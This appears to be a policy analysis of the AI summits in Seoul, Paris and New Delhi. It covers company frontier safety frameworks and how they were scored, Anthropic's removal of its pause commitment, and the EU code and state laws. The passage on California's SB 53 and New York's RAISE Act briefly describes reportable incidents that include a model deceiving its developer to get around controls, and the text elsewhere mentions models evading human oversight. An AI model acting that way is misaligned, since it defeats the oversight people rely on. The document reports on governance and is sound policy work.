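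The fourth step went further than anything companies had previously agreed to at a summit. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, and nobody is responsible for ruling on whether it has complied. Companies should seek advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments, but again only "as appropriate". They may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk. They may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change and explain why.

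There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the UK institute that access, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted.

### Who published a framework

Three of the sixteen, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had frameworks when they signed. Naver announced one in June 2024 and Magic did in July. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four that September, leaving out Naver's. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, there were twelve on *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. So seven companies published their first framework between September and March, the months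 around the deadline, which is good evidence that the date mattered.

The twelve included ten of the original sixteen signatories, though xAI had published only a draft and released its final version in August 2025. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks. This explains why some counts of defaulters are higher than six. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies.

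The companies had promised to do more than publish a document. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies against every component of the commitments and announced its results nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had fallen short, including Meta, which had published a framework. No company got better than a B-minus, and six got an F.

The companies that missed the deadline have mostly not caught up. When METR's list was archived again in December 2025, the same six companies were missing. In July 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The companies evidently suffered little for missing the deadline. No government has announced any consequence, and France, where Mistral is based, hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due.

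### How researchers have scored the frameworks

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on who is in charge, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed every score for consistency.

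Scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. They don't measure how far companies kept the Seoul commitments, because the standard was deliberately higher than anything the industry had reached. A company could lose marks for lacking an internal audit function, for example, which none had promised in Seoul. A more useful comparison is with a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion, which would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

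Several of the weaknesses concern things the companies did promise. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a stated way to measure severity. In Seoul the signatories had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version. By then, its Grok 4 model had exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Companies did better on procedure, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

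Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had written, so a careless company with a good document would score higher than a careful one with a thin document. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses broader evidence, including company surveys, test results and news reports up to June 2026. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on six subjects, including safety frameworks. The table shows the grades for safety frameworks next to the SaferAI scores.

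| Signatory | Framework published | SaferAI score, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | – |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | – |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | – |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D |
| Nvidia (joined later) | Yes | 16% | – |
| Magic (joined later) | Yes | 11% | – |
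| Naver | Yes | 10% | – |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | – | D− |
| Mistral | No | – | F |
| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | No | – | – |
| 01.AI, MiniMax (joined later) | No | – | – |
| IBM, Samsung | Related document only | – | – |

The two assessments agree on the leaders but not on Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a catastrophe might happen, which matters a lot if an assessment grades only the document.

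Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its graders share that view. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights, since its customers decide how to deploy the models and which safeguards to add. That objection is fair for some of the indicators but a poor excuse for having no framework. Mistral promised one knowing how it released its models, and it cannot take the weights back once they are public.

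### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model available, free to anyone, without publishing any safety test results. Developers usually report such results in a document called a model card. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said a week later that there was no model card because the release was "experimental".

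Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had apparently gone back on its promises, and Google later published a model card. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025). They wanted Google to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the letter, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

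Google has a reasonable defence on the wording. In Seoul the companies agreed to "publicly report" what their models can do, but they set no date and did not say whether an experimental release counts as deployment. Google's defence is weaker on an earlier promise, made at the White House in July 2023, to publish reports for all major public releases that went beyond the state of the art. The lawmakers were right about the purpose of the Seoul text, however, because outsiders can hardly use a safety report to question a release if the report appears after the public has the model.

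### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

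Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. A single company could not implement some of the strongest safeguards. For example, the think tank RAND had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research.

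The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological misuse. It also added a list of public but non-binding safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months that covers its public models and, in some cases, those it uses only internally.

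In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that the old commitment was never absolute. A footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would have been so burdensome.

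They disliked the change at first but came to accept it, because they thought an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. They still had serious objections. They thought a company that releases a model after reporting an unacceptable risk will attract less attention than one that breaks a promise to pause, and that Anthropic mostly assesses itself, since its risk reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances. They also thought a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported harsher reactions in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word and that some now considered all such commitments worthless.

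Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitments depends on which part one reads. It followed the rule for changing an approach by announcing the revision and explaining it at length. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for what competitors do, and Anthropic's policy no longer includes an equivalent. The argument for honesty is a persuasive defence of the new policy, but making it also amounts to admitting that a company in a competitive market would not keep the central Seoul promise on its own.

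Anthropic was not alone in this. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues had found that several companies measured their risks relative to their competitors', which would let the industry lower its standards together. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and Meta had also retreated. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a verifiable pause by all the leading developers, but neither offered to pause first.

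### From company frameworks to law

Legislators were making frameworks compulsory while companies were weakening theirs. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the detail until European technical standards are ready, in August 2027 at the earliest. Providers must meet the duties whether or not they sign the code, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance.

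The code's chapter on safety and security adopts the main idea of the Seoul commitments. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing severe risks that meets set criteria. Velasco and colleagues, writing while the code was still in draft, said it built on the commitments made at the summits. The commitments probably also influenced the code indirectly. A dozen companies had published frameworks by the time the experts were finishing the code, which made it hard for the industry to argue that the requirement was impractical.

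The code is also more exact than anything signed in Seoul. Companies that promised in 2024 to "work toward information sharing" must now report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, send updates every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also describe how they intend each model to behave, including which principles take priority and which requests it should refuse.

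Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, according to the Future of Life Institute. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Meta had agreed to the Seoul commitments, so it was evidently less willing to make a similar promise when a regulator would review the results. Mistral signed the code but has published no framework. The code requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may be able to meet its legal duties with a document the public never sees.

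California's SB 53 went further on publication. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. Under both laws, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Ministers in Seoul had described much the same danger two years earlier but attached no duty to it.

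It is uncertain how much of this legislation is due to the summit. Anthropic says its own policy helped inform the laws in California, New York and the EU, and three companies already had frameworks before the Seoul commitments. But twelve companies had them soon after the deadline. The summit made frameworks look like an industry standard that legislators could adopt.

The drawback of fining companies for breaking their own frameworks is that they can reduce their exposure by promising less. Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic already keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues compared it with the voluntary policy then in force and found the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

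## Paris, February 2025: a wider agenda and two refusals to sign

The third AI summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France, the host, renamed it the AI Action Summit, brought in India as co-chair and made frontier safety part of one of its five themes. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and 58 countries endorsed a joint statement. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, which had started the series.

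### Why France dropped "safety" from the name

Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecoms executive, ran the preparations as President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for AI. In July 2024 she explained the new name on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). She said that talk of safety tended to focus on risks, which kept people from being "on the front foot", and that after two summits governments also had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". She planned to take stock of the companies' voluntary commitments but not to ask for more. She thought technical standards would work better, with public reporting of how well each company met them.

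Bouverot also wanted the conversation to reach beyond "the happy few". Countries without an AI industry had told her that they needed computing power, data and practical training. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reported that seven countries, including France, took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none.

France had national reasons too. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, pointed out that France had signed the earlier declarations while playing down the risks they described, and had nearly caused the AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. In Carnegie's view, a French government commission on AI co-chaired by Bouverot had largely dismissed those risks as hype. France also had an industry to promote. The press kit has four pages on the country's strengths, including plentiful nuclear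 electricity for data centres, before it gets to the summit's aims.

### Five tracks and a week of events

Each track had its own envoy and a working group that met from the summer of 2024.

| Track | Main subjects | Planned result |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Data, open models and skills for countries and groups that lack them | A global platform to support such work |
| Future of work | Jobs, training and talks with unions | A network of observatories to track AI's effects on work |
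| Innovation and culture | Wider use of AI, copyright, reliable news | A project to bring AI to more languages and countries |
| Trust in AI | Safety, cybersecurity, disinformation, discrimination | Shared technical tools and standards, and a review of companies' safety commitments |
| Global governance | Gaps and overlaps among international bodies | A common picture of what exists and what is missing |

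The trust track covered serious misuse of AI by malicious people, but the agenda left out the possibility that a system could escape human control. Bouverot said before the summit that there was no evidence of that risk, which was defensible as a description of the models of the time. The *International AI Safety Report*, published twelve days before the summit, also judged that those models could not yet escape human control, but it found experts deeply divided about the years ahead.

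More than 800 people took part in the working groups, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). India sat on the steering committee and in all five groups, and co-chaired the one on global governance. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by that group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, reports that the group brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations.

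The summit closed a week of events that began with a scientific conference and a cultural weekend. On 10 February, companies, researchers, campaigners and officials met at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris. Leaders held their plenary session there the next day, while investors and companies attended a "Business Day" at Station F, a start-up campus. More than 40 heads of state and government came, according to Fortune (2025).

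### What the statement left out

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities for its signatories: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without market concentration, better jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to two United Nations projects, a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

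Only the fifth paragraph, which is three sentences long, is about safety. Governments agreed that the benefits of AI depended on "advancing Trust and Safety". They commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They also promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", which is the only place the word "risks" appears in the text.

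The Paris statement dropped most of the vocabulary of the first two summits. It did not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, loss of control, biological or chemical weapons, the testing of models or the network of safety institutes. It also omitted the *International AI Safety Report*, although governments had agreed at Bletchley Park to support it. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to bring proposals on risk thresholds to Paris, but the statement contained none. The companies' safety frameworks, due at the same summit, fared better because each company had publicly promised to deliver one and did not need the host to take it up.

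France had settled the safety wording before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that the member states were asked to endorse the text on 5 February and had all voted in favour by the evening of the 6th. The safety paragraph in the draft that officials circulated the next day, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is identical to the final one. The governance paragraph changed. In the draft, governments said they had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance, which had been the governance group's main task for seven months. In the final version, they only took note of discussions in other forums.

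Press reports differed on how many countries signed. The list that the Prime Minister of Canada published with the text has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. An earlier list from Macron's press office also had 58 entries, but it included Estonia twice and omitted Cambodia. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters reported that, according to Macron's office, more countries might join in the hours after the event. Late additions probably explain why Climate Action, an environmental news site, counted 61 countries. All 27 EU members signed, compared with six that took part at Bletchley Park, so the EU accounts for 21 of the 30 countries by which the total grew. African signatories rose from three to seven.

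### Vance's speech and the American refusal

JD Vance, the US vice president, addressed the leaders on 11 February, on his first official trip abroad. He told them that he had not come to discuss AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", and would talk about "AI opportunity" instead. Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) has the transcript. Vance made four points:

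1. The United States would keep its AI technology the world's "gold standard" and wanted to be other countries' partner of choice.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI had to remain free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for censorship.
4. The administration wanted AI to make workers more productive, not to replace them.

He then criticized European rules. He said the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation", and that the EU's data protection law burdened smaller firms with legal costs. He warned governments considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies that the United States would not accept it. He also cautioned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, which the German broadcaster DW took as a reference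 to China. According to DW, he left before Macron's closing address.

The US government never explained its refusal to sign, as the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted. The Press Association mentioned reports that American officials disliked the references to "sustainable and inclusive AI", in a story carried by LBC (*UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). Vance's speech suggests a further reason, since he regarded the threat to information integrity, the one risk that the signatories promised to address, as a pretext for censorship.

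Macron and Vance were closer on regulation in general than the US refusal to sign suggests. Vance welcomed a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's discussions. Macron told the same audience that he also favoured cutting red tape, but insisted that people would not trust AI without some rules.

### The British refusal

The British government gave its reasons on the day and repeated them five months later. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. But she said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". The prime minister's office denied that the UK was following the United States, and a spokesperson said the decision was about "our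 own national interest".

Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that the trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal as a way to keep working closely with American partners, while the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought it endangered Britain's reputation on safety. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attributed the decision partly to a wish to align with Washington.

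Britain's complaint described the text accurately. The text contained almost nothing on security, and a late change had made the governance paragraph even vaguer. The complaint also fitted British policy, since within days the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Yet thin wording is an odd reason to refuse a non-binding text, particularly one that included praise for Britain's own summit, because a government can sign and say that it wanted more. Relations with the new US administration probably made refusing more attractive, however much the stated reasons mattered.

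### The money, and how much of it arrived

The first track produced the main new institution, Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI. Fortune (2025) reported that it would start with $400 million from the French government, other countries, companies and philanthropies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its funders included Google and Salesforce. Martin Tisné, the French envoy who led the track, was also chief executive of the AI Collaborative, another founding funder. At its launch, Current AI (2025) announced plans to widen access to datasets, invest in open-source tools and measure AI's social and environmental effects. It listed trust and safety, and AI auditing, among its fields.

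Current AI is working on a free, public alternative to the large companies' models, as *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described in July 2026. But its commitments were still $400 million, as at the launch, after more than a quarter of the five years had passed.

The investment pledges were far larger and are harder to check. Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France over five years, most of it from private and foreign investors. The Journal's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on 'ethical' AI* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched a plan the next day to channel €200 billion of public and private money into European AI. The plan, called InvestAI, was meant to help pay for very large computing centres known as gigafactories, but these had stalled by the time of the Dublin summit.

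It is unclear how much of the €109 billion investors have spent. France has meanwhile attracted new pledges. By June 2026 these included up to €75 billion for data centres from the Japanese investor SoftBank and a total of €93 billion from that year's Choose France, an annual investment event (Stanciuc, 2026, *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch built on other people's billions*). The new pledges show that investors remain interested in France, but not whether they have kept the earlier ones.

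Some of the smaller promises were easier to keep. The International Energy Agency launched its promised observatory on AI's electricity use in April 2025. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union set up a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which UNEP describes as a forum for dialogue and joint projects.

### The argument over whether Paris sidelined safety

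Several of the people most worried about frontier AI thought the summit had done too little to address the risks. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, said the science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity" (Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025)). Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the omission of such risks from a leaked draft "a recipe for disaster".

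Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also spoke of a missed opportunity. He expected AI systems to match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030 at the latest, and perhaps by 2026 or 2027. He wanted governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Only one of his three complaints was about safety. He also said that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian states, which no host could have put into a text that China was expected to sign. His third complaint was about economic disruption, to which France had given a whole track.

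The organisers answered that the earlier summits had excluded most countries and most of the harms that people already faced. Tasioulas and his co-authors, who work on AI ethics at Oxford, agreed about the harms and welcomed the move away from existential threats towards human rights, sustainability and work, but they criticised the summit for the lack of a common approach to regulation among democracies. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, was confident that the right people were discussing safety in Paris even if the official results did not show it. An article on eTrade for all, a trade and development site, went further and judged the summit a success because it had rebalanced the debate about risk.

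Unions and campaign groups had complained that Britain left them out of the first summit. France corrected that fault, and civil society was due to make up a third of the participants in Paris, according to *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. But widening the meeting did not require a vaguer statement. Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria had all signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which explicitly addressed weapons and human oversight. The Paris statement could have included a few similar sentences without weakening the other tracks. Leaving them out did not persuade the United States to sign.

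France mostly did what Jonas Tallberg calls agenda-structuring. It kept safety on the programme but gave it a smaller share of the meeting, placed it beside disinformation and discrimination, and scheduled the tracks in parallel, so nobody could follow them all. It left loss of control off the agenda, which Tallberg calls agenda-exclusion. The guests could do little about this. Britain withheld its signature over the statement's weak treatment of security, but the statement went ahead without it. France later returned to the subject in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

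## New Delhi, February 2026: development, access and investment

India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the fourth AI summit in New Delhi in the week of 16 February 2026. It called the meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused it on how developing countries could obtain and use AI. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Thirteen companies made two new promises, about usage data and testing in more languages, and the Indian government announced more than $200 billion of investment.

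### How India framed the summit

India gave the summit one "mantra", impact; three "sutras", or themes (people, planet and progress); and seven "chakras", or working groups. Each group took one subject and produced documents or projects to be listed in the declaration. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, contrasts India's agenda with that of the earlier summits, where governments had mainly discussed how to develop and govern frontier models. India wanted them to discuss how to get AI into use in farming, healthcare, schools and public services.

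The event was also a public exhibition. More than 300 exhibitors took part, and between 500,000 and 600,000 people attended, compared with about 150 at Bletchley Park. Over twenty heads of state or government came, though none from the United States or China. According to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year, China's biggest holiday.

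India was the first host from the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its circumstances help explain its choice of subjects. According to Singh and colleagues, India generates nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but has only about 3 per cent of global data centre capacity. It also had an industry to promote, as France had a year earlier. The Bengaluru company Sarvam AI used the summit to launch a language model that works in 22 Indian languages.

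The wider case for these subjects is that few countries own the technology. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Most other governments will buy and use AI that others built, so a summit about frontier models gives them little to decide. Their more pressing questions are what AI costs, whether it works in their languages, and whether a foreign supplier could cut them off. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital needed access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Mistral sells itself as an alternative to American suppliers, but many European participants shared the worry.

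Developing countries can also learn from each other, because many have similar problems, such as overstretched health services. Singh and colleagues write that AI projects often succeed in a trial but never grow. One working group therefore set up the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection that describes each project in the same format, including its results and what it took to run. One example is Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms and now being tested in Africa, where some countries share India's common-law tradition. The essays recommend that the collection include failures, and warn that it will go out of date without permanent funding. Carnegie India helped to create the collection, so the essays are not a disinterested source.

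These are good reasons for governments to meet about access and development, but weaker reasons to drop frontier safety. Frontier safety was the original purpose of the series, and leaders have few other regular meetings devoted to it.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The declaration has a section for each working group.

| Heading | Main aim | What the working group produced |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to AI and connectivity | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
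| Economic growth and social good | Wider use of applications that work | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security and public trust | Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of tools, benchmarks and good practices |
| Science | Better access to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging experience |
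| Human capital | Skills and training | Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Lower energy use and cost | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |

Governments mostly "take note" of these products, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without adopting it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the official text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the list of endorsers. Only 25 countries and organisations separately endorsed the charter, the main product on access.

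Governments stated that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They named no dangers, whereas ministers in Seoul had written about biological weapons and models that evade human oversight, and even the Paris statement had mentioned risks to information integrity.

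The omission of "safety" looks deliberate. The working group was called Safe and Trusted AI, but the corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". The group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which apparently became the Trusted AI Commons. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, 6 in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi declaration also does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, although India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had written a foreword to the latest edition.

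The official list has 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Twelve are African, up from seven in Paris, although Nigeria and South Africa are not among them. Press reports give lower totals because countries kept joining after the summit. There were 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

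### Why the United States and the United Kingdom signed

India left out most of what the US government was thought to dislike in the Paris statement, including the words "sustainable" and "inclusive" and the reference to information integrity. The new text includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty".

It also omits the United Nations' scientific panel and its dialogue on AI governance, which the Paris signatories had supported. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a research group at the Atlantic Council, called this omission "particularly striking". The omission suited the US government, whose delegation leader, Michael Kratsios, used his speech to reject global governance of AI and urge other countries to build their own AI capacity on American technology.

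The United States also had commercial and strategic reasons to support its host. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to make supply chains for chips and minerals less dependent on China. The two governments also announced an AI partnership and promised "pro-innovation" regulation, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group. A public refusal to sign would have been awkward alongside these agreements.

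The British signature is harder to explain from the text. The New Delhi Declaration says even less about global governance than the Paris statement and only general things about security, so Britain could have refused again on the same grounds as in Paris. The most obvious difference was that the United States signed this time, which supports the suspicion some had in 2025 that Britain had partly followed Washington.

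Leaders did not help draft the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a version that EU governments received on 10 February, differs from the final text only in small corrections to the English. But India did not publish the declaration until two days after the leaders met, probably because it was still collecting signatures.

Singh and colleagues see the long list of endorsers as proof that a country from the Global South can set the terms of a major technology negotiation. India did choose the subjects, but it won over the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris by asking even less of them. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of agreement on how to govern AI.

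### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group names eleven of the thirteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. All seven foreign companies had also signed the Seoul commitments.

They made two promises:

1. They will analyse how people use their AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
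2. They will improve how they test their systems in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect.

In Seoul, companies had promised to set limits on severe risks and to hold back any model that exceeded them. The New Delhi commitments place no conditions on releasing a model, and both are much easier to keep because they serve the companies' own interests. Anthropic, for example, announced at the summit that India had become its second-largest market, so it has a strong commercial reason to test its models in Indian languages.

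The second promise matters for safety, even though India presented it as a question of inclusion. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, reports that companies rarely do safety training in languages other than English and that there is growing evidence that safeguards work less well in them. Most multilingual safety tests cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Someone who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack can ask in a language the developer has not tested. Frontier safety and access for the Global South overlap here, and a host could have put both into the declaration.

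Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), who had campaigned for such tests, called the promise "a massive step forward" in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*. But they wanted independent evaluators to run the tests and companies to publish the results regularly. They also warned against translating English tests. A health test written for Western users might contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India.

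Signatories are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire backed by the G7. The questionnaire takes three or four hours to complete, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and none of its seven sections specifically covers usage data or languages. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) found after the first round of reporting that the framework's flexibility had attracted a variety of organisations but made their answers hard to compare. It will therefore be difficult to tell from these reports which companies have kept their commitments.

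### The investment figures

Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported that he also put infrastructure commitments at more than $250 billion. The main pledges included both new announcements and existing plans.

| Investor | Amount | Period | New or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and its telecoms arm, Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | Announced at the summit |
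| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 | Announced at the summit; expands existing data centres |
| Microsoft | $50 billion across the Global South | By 2030 | Earlier plan; $17.5 billion for India dates from 2025 |
| Google | $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam | – | Earlier plan, restated |
| Yotta, with Nvidia | $2–3 billion | – | Announced at the summit |
| Blackstone and partners | $600 million for Neysa, a cloud company | – | Announced at the summit |

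Reliance and Adani pledged $210 billion between them, so almost all the new money was Indian. But Reliance's pledge runs for seven years and Adani's for about nine. At an even pace, they would invest a little over $50 billion in the first two years. The other deals in the table are far too small to make up the rest of the two-year figure, even with Microsoft's and Google's earlier plans included, so that figure is hard to believe.

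Even the new pledges may not have resulted from the summit. India's 2026–27 budget had already given cloud companies a long tax holiday if they used data centres in the country, and Singh and colleagues think this prepared the way for some of the announcements.

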